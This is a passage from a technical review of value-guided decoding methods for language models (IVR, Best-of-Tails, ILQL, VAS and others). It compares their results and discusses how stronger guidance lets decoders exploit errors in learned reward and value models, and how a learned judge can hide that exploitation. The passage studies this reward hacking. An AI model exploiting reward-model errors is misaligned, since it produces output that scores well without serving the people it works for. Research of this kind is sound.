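| FUDGE | 2.7 | 4.05 |
| VAS | 2.7 | 4.15 |
| IVR, one round | 2.8 | 4.25 |
| IVR, two rounds | 3.1 | 4.3 |

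The second round made a clear difference in dialogue but hardly any in summaries. A third round raised the dialogue reward only to 3.15. Liu, Li and colleagues also sampled with guidance instead of using beam search. As they strengthened the guidance, the reward of the older value methods on summaries began to fall once the KL divergence passed 0.4. IVR was still ahead at 0.8, with a reward of about 3.5. This would be expected if the older value models were unreliable on text far from the reference model's own.

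These rewards come from the same reward model that supplied the training targets, so they show that the value model predicts this reward better, not that the responses are better. A comparison by GPT-4 gives better evidence. It preferred the IVR-guided dialogue model's responses to those of its reference model in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 68.5 percent for VAS and 72.5 percent for DPO. By the paper's estimate, training for IVR took half as much computation as DPO but eight times as much as FUDGE or VAS.

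An experiment on harmful requests suggests that the variety of the value data also matters. Liu, Li and colleagues trained one value model on responses from a safety-tuned Llama 3 and another on responses from a version without safety tuning. The second value model guided both language models better. It raised the untuned model's rate of safe responses from 65.3 to 86.2 percent, while the first raised it to 81.0. They suspect that the untuned model's responses were more diverse. A simpler explanation is that those responses contained more unsafe text, so the value model was trained on more examples of what to avoid. The test used only 200 prompts, so the difference between the two value models is about ten prompts.

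IVR reduces the need for pessimism but keeps the constraint to the reference model. Its guided sampler considers only the reference model's k most likely tokens, and Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents the method from finding good responses outside that model's usual range. IVR also requires a reward model that can score new text, so a developer who has only a fixed dataset can't use it.

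### Letting the score distribution decide

*Best-of-Tails* avoids a general answer and chooses between optimism and pessimism separately for each prompt. Hsu and colleagues scale the reward model's scores r to lie between 0 and 1 and describe how crowded the top of the range is with a number κ:

share of responses with a score of at least 1 − u ≈ u^(1/κ)

About 56 percent of responses score within 0.1 of the maximum when κ = 4, 10 percent when κ = 1, and one in 10,000 when κ = 0.25. Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, whereas *Catastrophic Goodhart* uses the term for rare errors of unlimited size.

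One analysis gives an upper bound on how far a selection rule falls short of the best policy. The bound is a term that grows with the reward model's error and the distance from the reference model, minus the gain in estimated reward. It is lower with a strong preference for the highest scores when high scores are rare, and with a milder one when they are common, because a strong preference then adds more error than gain. Comparing upper bounds does not prove that one rule performs better than the other.

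The method estimates κ from the best candidates. With 16 candidates it compares the four highest scores with the fifth, averaging the logarithm of how many times closer each of the four is to the maximum. If the top five scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.84 and 0.80, the estimate is 1.26. If they are 0.42, 0.41, 0.405, 0.402 and 0.40, it is 0.016. A formula converts this into a parameter α between 1 and 2:

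α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀)

In the main experiments, κ₀ is the median of κ over all prompts. With κ₀ = 0.1, the value shown for one of the tests, the two examples give α = 1.93 and α = 1.13. The program then picks one candidate at random with a weight of

( 1 + (α − 1) · r / β )^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exp(r/β), as under a KL penalty. At α = 2, it is linear in the score, as under a chi-squared penalty. The table shows how much more weight a response with a score of 1 gets than one with a score of 0.5, at β = 0.05.

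| α | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|
| 1 (limit) | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 58 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 1.9 |

Most of the change happens close to α = 1. A prompt with the median κ gets α = 1.5, which at this β is already nearly as cautious as α = 2. A prompt gets α = 1.1 only if its κ is one ninth of the median.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three language models and four reward models, using up to 1,024 candidates. With Best-of-N and its exponentially weighted version, accuracy typically rose at first and then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. The pessimistic rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early. *Best-of-Tails* reached a higher peak accuracy than the pessimistic rule and kept it as the number of candidates grew. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a test of general instructions, although a second reward model served as a proxy for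 true quality in that test.

The pessimistic rule in this comparison may respond less to scores than InferenceTimePessimism, the rule it represents. InferenceTimePessimism subtracts an offset from every score before applying its linear weights, but the formula Hsu and colleagues give for it omits the offset. In the earlier example of one overrated response in a thousand, the original rule gives that response 11 times the weight of an ordinary one, while the formula without the offset gives it only about twice the weight. If the experiments used the formula as written, part of the early plateau comes from a rule that barely responds to scores.

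The estimate of κ is also noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that scores with several peaks can distort it.

### Answers with and without a checker

The pessimists' main reply is that pass@k rewards variety and doesn't penalize wrong answers. That suits a system with a reliable checker, such as a program that runs tests on generated code, because if one of 16 programs passes, the other 15 do no harm. But a system that answers a medical question has to give one answer. It will probably choose the one with the highest learned value, so a single overrated answer among 16 is enough to make it wrong.

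Yu, Li and Wang distinguish between having a correct solution among the samples and picking it out, and their criticism of guided search concerns the first. Their one-sample results fit the pessimists' reply. When the system could return only one solution, following the verifier scored more than 20 points higher than plain sampling, and exploring by Thompson sampling scored 7.6 points lower than ordinary guided search.

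In Asymmetric PPO, the mean of two critics beat the minimum. This does not settle the case against pessimism, because the critics only supplied a baseline and were not used to choose tokens.

Pessimists can also argue that caution protects good paths during the search. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* treats selection as robust optimization, choosing partial solutions that remain good choices even if the PRM's scores are wrong by a plausible amount. The method needs no new training and aims to stop inflated scores from crowding out promising paths. It should help where the inflated scores are also the uncertain ones. It could make the pruning worse in the example at the start of this section, where the heads gave similar scores to the common mistake but more varied scores to the correct approach.

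A developer could also use different rules at different stages. Thompson sampling would keep the unusual approach in the search while there are still several places to fill. An uncertainty penalty would apply only to the choice among finished solutions, when the heads evaluate the whole argument and may no longer disagree about it. If they still do, the penalty will favor the more familiar answer, even when the unusual one is right.

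## What happens when decoding follows the learned values more strongly

The dispute over pessimism matters most at high guidance strength, where the reference model restrains the decoder least. The steering rule shows which protections should last as w grows. Suppose that two tokens are equally good, but one is 1,000 times less likely under the reference model. The decoder gives the rare token more probability than the common one once

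overestimate > c + log(1000) / w

The overestimate is how much the value head overrates the rare token relative to the common one, and c is how much a penalty lowers the rare token's value. The table gives this threshold for rewards between 0 and 1.

| Guidance strength w | No penalty | Penalty of c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.38 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| No limit (Q-values alone) | 0 | 0.30 |

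As w grows, the protection from the reference model shrinks toward zero, while the protection from the penalty stays at 0.3. A filter that removes unlikely tokens also works at any w.

In a real model, c differs from token to token and nobody knows the overestimates in advance, so answering the question requires experiments. The most complete published test is in the appendix tables of Snell and colleagues (2022), which cover several tasks and many guidance strengths with GPT-2 small. Newer decoders steer much larger models, but their published sweeps are less detailed.

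### Upvotes and toxicity on Reddit

In one experiment, Snell and colleagues used real upvotes to train ILQL to reply to Reddit comments. The training reward was 10 for a comment with a positive number of upvotes and 0 otherwise. No Reddit user voted on the model's own replies, so the researchers trained a classifier on separate comments to predict whether a reply would get a positive number of upvotes. A reply scores 10 if the predicted probability is above 50% and 0 otherwise. Because these rewards span ten points, w = 1 has the same effect here as w = 10 would with rewards between 0 and 1.

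The table compares ILQL with its single-step variant. On this task, the two differ only in the expectile τ, which is 0.6 for ILQL and 0.5 for the variant. Both use the same conservative penalty (α = 0.25) and the same reference model. Entropy, in nats, measures how varied the replies to a prompt are. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the reply a real user wrote, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method and w | Score (0–10) | Entropy | ROUGE-L |
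|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL, w = 1 | 6.29 | 39.11 | 5 |
| ILQL, w = 8 | 9.05 | 1.55 | 1 |
| ILQL, w = 32 | 9.83 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Single-step, w = 1 | 6.23 | 33.75 | 5 |
| Single-step, w = 8 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Single-step, w = 32 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

ILQL leads the single-step variant 9.83 to 6.23 on this task when each method uses its best setting, but at w = 1 the two are nearly tied. As w grows, ILQL's score rises toward the maximum, while the single-step variant's falls almost to zero, well below the fine-tuned reference model's 4.87. The conservative penalty did not prevent this drop.

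It is less clear that ILQL's values were better. An entropy of 0.18 nats corresponds to about 1.2 equally likely replies per prompt, so at w = 32 both methods produce nearly the same reply each time they are given the same prompt. Their scores therefore depend on how the classifier rates those few replies, which may explain why one method ends near 10 and the other near 0. The published margins of error match the variation between 1,024 test prompts and do not include variation between training runs. With such a small difference in τ, another run of either method might have produced different replies.

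The low ROUGE-L scores are also hard to interpret. The fine-tuned model only reaches 7, because a comment can have many good replies that share few words. For ILQL, BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, falls only from 0.83 at w = 1 to 0.81 at w = 32. ROUGE-L probably dropped partly because the replies got shorter, which would also lower entropy.

ILQL discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per token, so its training targets favor short replies even when the values contain no errors. A 50-token reply that is certain to earn 10 points is worth about 6.1 at the start, the same as a very short reply with a 61 percent chance of earning 10 points. This preference has little effect at low guidance strength, but at w = 32 it can determine almost every choice. It can't explain the single-step variant's collapse, because a reply that earns 0.09 is worth little however short it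 is.

For toxicity, the reward is 0 for a harmless reply, −5 for a moderately toxic one and −10 for a very toxic one, according to an OpenAI filter. ILQL's average improves from −2.15 at w = 1 to a perfect 0.00 at w = 32, while its entropy falls from 290 nats to 2 and its ROUGE-L score from 7 to 0.35. The single-step variant also reaches a perfect score, but at w = 32 all its text-similarity scores are exactly zero. BERTScore normally stays near 0.8 on this task even for replies with almost no words in common with the real one, so the model was probably writing empty replies, which are never toxic.

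Snell and colleagues also ran a study with 41 human raters, which confirmed that steering reduced toxicity. The raters labeled none of 164 ILQL replies at w = 32 as toxic, compared with 4 of 164 at w = 4 and 43 of 159 from the fine-tuned model. But when they compared five replies generated at w = 4 with five generated at w = 32, they judged the w = 4 replies more diverse in 282 of 289 cases. The raters judged only toxicity and diversity, so we can't tell from this study whether the nontoxic replies were worth reading.

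### Decoding from the Q-values alone

At the extreme, the decoder ignores the reference model and always picks the token with the highest Q-value. This failed on Wordle but gave ILQL its best result in the dialogues with the yes-or-no penalty. The table shows how scores changed as decoding approached this extreme. It includes per-token CQL, whose training targets are computed by searching the whole vocabulary. Scores closer to zero are better, and the Wordle scores are not comparable with the others.

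| w | Wordle, ILQL (α = 0.0001) | Dialogue, ILQL (α = 1) | Dialogue, CQL (α = 0.1) | Dialogue, CQL (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.13 | −6.65 | −10.08 | −7.84 |
| 8 | −2.13 | −5.92 | −10.97 | −7.53 |
| 16 | −2.31 | −5.69 | −12.92 | −7.45 |
| Q-values alone | −6.00 | −5.57 | −10.74 | −7.32 |

The ILQL columns use the best-performing τ for each task, 0.8 for Wordle and 0.7 for dialogue. The pattern was the same at the other settings. The single-step variant also got −6.00 on Wordle, the worst possible score, when it decoded from the Q-values alone. In the dialogues, stronger guidance helped at every τ.

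The Wordle scores drop suddenly because the reference model still rules out most nonsense at w = 16. If it makes a letter e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely than the best one, the value head has to overrate that letter by more than 10/16, or about 0.63, before the decoder ranks it first. That is a fairly large error when each wrong guess lowers the return by 1. Without the reference model, any overestimate that the weak penalty leaves uncorrected is enough to change the ranking.

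The two tasks differ in much more than α, so these results only suggest that a strong enough penalty and the reference model can substitute for each other in ruling out implausible tokens. The dialogue model started from GPT-2's pretrained weights, while the Wordle model started from random ones. The Wordle model chose among 26 letters and had a learning rate ten times lower. Its data came from tweets that recorded only the colored feedback for each guess, so Snell and colleagues had to fill in words that fitted the colors. Any of these differences could have contributed to the contrast in results. Snell and colleagues did not try a strong penalty on Wordle or a negligible one with ILQL in the dialogues.

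The CQL columns are a better comparison because the task, the data and the starting weights stay the same. Raising w from 4 to 16 lowered the score by almost three points with α = 0.1, but raised it by 0.4 with α = 1. We would expect this if a strong enough penalty makes high guidance strength safer. But in CQL a larger α also reduces the overestimates that enter the training targets, so the penalty may have helped by making the values more accurate in general, rather than by taking over the reference model's role during decoding.

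With α = 0.1, the Q-values alone also scored better than w = 16, which neither explanation predicts. Nonsensical questions may have drawn fewer yes-or-no answers from the simulated partner and so avoided the extra penalty.

A strong penalty harms good but rare tokens, but this seems to have mattered little in the dialogues. The ILQL model with the yes-or-no reward had a ROUGE-L score of 25, close to the fine-tuned model's 27, so it found better questions while still phrasing them much as people do. A task whose best answers use unusual wording would be a harder test.

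### Why a learned judge can hide exploitation

Most of these scores come from learned models, which can share errors with the value head. Suppose 50,000 tokens are equally good and a greedy decoder picks one whose value is 0.42 too high, as in the first example of overestimation. If a judge's errors were independent of the value head's, its scores would show no gain on average. If they were as large as the value head's and had a correlation of 0.8 with them, the judge would overrate the chosen tokens by about 0.34, so its scores would include most of the false gain.

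The upvote classifier may share some of the value heads' errors. The two were trained on different comments, but those comments came from the same collection, and both networks started from pretrained language models. If short, polite comments usually get upvotes in that collection, both can learn to overrate them where real users would ignore them.

The cutoff in the classifier's score makes the problem worse. Suppose half of the reference model's replies have a 90 percent chance of a positive number of upvotes, and the other half have a 10 percent chance. Their average score and average true reward are both 5. If steering replaces them all with bland replies that have a 55 percent chance, the average score rises to 10, but the true reward rises only to 5.5.

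In another version of the experiment, the classifier supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. ILQL then scored a perfect 10.00 from w = 8 upward, and so did the single-step variant, with an entropy of 0.01 nats or less. These scores show that steering found replies the classifier rates highly, but they are no evidence that Reddit users would have upvoted the replies, because the classifier's mistakes don't show up in its own scores.

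Snell and colleagues also scored each model on rewards it had not trained on, and the results give more reason for doubt. The upvote classifier gave 9.07 out of 10 to the model trained only to avoid toxicity, but 7.06 to a model fine-tuned only on comments that real users had upvoted. The classifier probably gives high scores to short, inoffensive text of any kind. Harmless comments may well get more upvotes, but it is hard to believe that the first model's nearly uniform replies would be more popular than the second model's.

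The ILQL model trained on real upvotes, which had an upvote score of 9.83, averaged −5.00 on the toxicity filter with no variation between replies, so the filter must have labeled every reply moderately toxic. The two scores do not strictly contradict each other, because Reddit users do upvote some toxic comments. The filter may also have mislabeled some stock phrase. In either case, the problem could not be detected from the upvote score.

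In early trials, human raters failed to judge upvotes reliably, partly because many comments were short phrases such as "Thank you" and the raters did not know which community each comment would appear in. Snell and colleagues therefore treat the classifier as the closest available approximation of the true reward.

The dialogue scores have a similar weakness, because a learned simulator answers the questions and another learned model guesses the image. In one published dialogue, the best questioner under the yes-or-no reward asks twice what color a kite is. The simulator first answers that it is black and white, then that it is black. A human partner would have noticed the repetition, but the reward does not penalize it.

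If a value head overestimates the score that a reward model will give the finished text, scoring the text with that reward model reveals the error. If the reward model itself overrates the text, only people, an exact checker or a sufficiently different model can reveal it.

### Later decoders with a second judge

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) checked their results with a second judge in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. Their method, VAS, steers 7-billion-parameter Llama models with a separate value network. At each step, it estimates values only for the reference model's most likely tokens and gives all other tokens the average of these values. A rare token can still appear, but never because the value network overestimated its value.

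A comparison of VAS and PPO varied the KL divergence from the reference model and measured both the reward and how often GPT-4 preferred each method's summaries to the reference model's. VAS beat PPO on both measures for faithfulness to the source and coverage of the main ideas. For conciseness, PPO earned the higher reward but had a much lower win rate than VAS. Judging by reward alone would therefore have favored PPO, even though GPT-4 preferred VAS in 56.2 percent of direct comparisons on conciseness.

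This is good evidence that a second judge can expose reward errors, but it doesn't show that the value network's estimates were free of them. VAS may have exploited the reward model less because its value network predicted the reward only roughly. A more accurate value network follows the reward model more closely, including where the reward model is wrong. When Han and colleagues tripled the training data from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the network's squared error fell from 0.852 to 0.676 and the average reward rose from 0.287 to 0.411. They did not report how GPT-4 judged this improvement.

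In another experiment, raising the guidance strength of a value network trained to shorten responses lowered the average word count steadily. Words can be counted exactly, without a learned judge, but the count doesn't show whether the shorter responses were still useful.

Mudgal and colleagues had already found that token-by-token steering worked much better with an exact reward than with a learned one. With response length as the exact reward, steering achieved more length than PPO or DPO for the same KL divergence. It gave little improvement over the trained policies on helpful and harmless dialogue, where the reward was learned, as judged by a much larger language model. Their value models picked the response people preferred only 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the reward model, so noisy values were probably part of the reason. The sweep also stopped at a divergence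 of 10 nats, before the range where exploitation should be worst.

Steering worked much better in the same dialogues when the decoder sampled several blocks of up to 32 tokens from the reference model and kept the block with the highest value. Larger blocks gave better results. This fits the idea that choosing among fluent candidates leaves fewer errors to exploit than choosing among all tokens. But blockwise steering toward helpfulness also made responses longer, and the win rate fell when Mudgal and colleagues added a reward to keep the length constant. Without human ratings, we can't tell whether the longer answers were more helpful or the judge favored length.

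*Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, the paper on iterative value refinement (IVR), sweeps guidance strength but does not use a second judge at each setting. Liu and colleagues report one GPT-4 win rate per method, which they describe as a sanity check. Errors in the value models can still show up in the reward curves. On summaries, the older methods' reward had fallen below 3.2, roughly the unsteered model's level, at a KL divergence of 0.8, where IVR still scored higher. The divergence appears to be an average per token, which would put a 40-token summary about 32 nats from the reference model, far beyond the range that Mudgal and colleagues tested.

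None of these three decoders lowers a token's value when the estimate is uncertain or the token is absent from the data. Their results show how long the reference model and better value data can delay a decline, but not whether a penalty would have helped on a larger model.

### Declines that do not come from overestimated values

A score that falls as guidance grows is not proof of exploitation either. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) reports a steep decline in a method with no value head. The method steers a model along the difference between its own output and a weaker reference's. Moderate guidance helped, but with stronger guidance a model with 1.4 billion parameters lost 8 points on the GSM8K math problems at a strength of 0.8 and 20 points at 1.0. On a programming test, it lost 10 and 22 points. Both tests have checkable answers, so a biased judge can't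 explain these losses.

Training a policy on learned values can also fail because a few examples dominate training and make the updates very noisy. When Snell and colleagues trained a model to imitate the dialogue data with extra weight on high-advantage tokens, raising the multiplier on the advantage from 4 to 8 lowered the score from −5.96 to −11.75, worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The method imitates only tokens in the data, so it can't exploit the values of unseen ones. But at a multiplier of 8, a token with an advantage of 1 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with an advantage of 0, compared with 55 times at a multiplier of 4.

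Even exact values can produce a decline. *Q♯* (2025) proves that Controlled Decoding can fail to maximize reward no matter how weak the KL penalty is, because it computes its values as if the reference model would write the rest of the text. VAS does too. In the proof's example, these decoders can also end up further from the reference model than the optimal policy while getting less reward.

For example, suppose the reference model starts 1 percent of its texts with token A and the rest with token B. Every text that starts with A gets a reward of 0.5. Of the texts that start with B, 40 percent get 1 and the rest get 0, depending on the later tokens. The exact values are therefore 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. The table shows the average reward when the decoder steers with these values at every step.

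| w | Share starting with A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 3% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 0.50 |

At w = 10, the reference model's preference for B still decides the first token, and the values then guide the text to a reward of 1. At w = 100, the decoder follows the slightly higher value of A and gets only half that reward. A plot of these results would closely resemble one of over-optimization, although no value is wrong. A pessimistic penalty would not help. The decoder needs values that account for its own later choices, which repeated maximization and training on guided text are both meant to provide.

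This can explain only a limited decline. If the values are exact for the reference model and rewards are not discounted, steering toward higher values cannot bring the average reward below the reference model's own. A fall below that level therefore points to errors in the values or to a judge that disagrees with the training reward. On Reddit, the single-step variant fell to 0.09, far below the reference model's 4.87. The older methods also fell below the reference model on summaries, but by much less.
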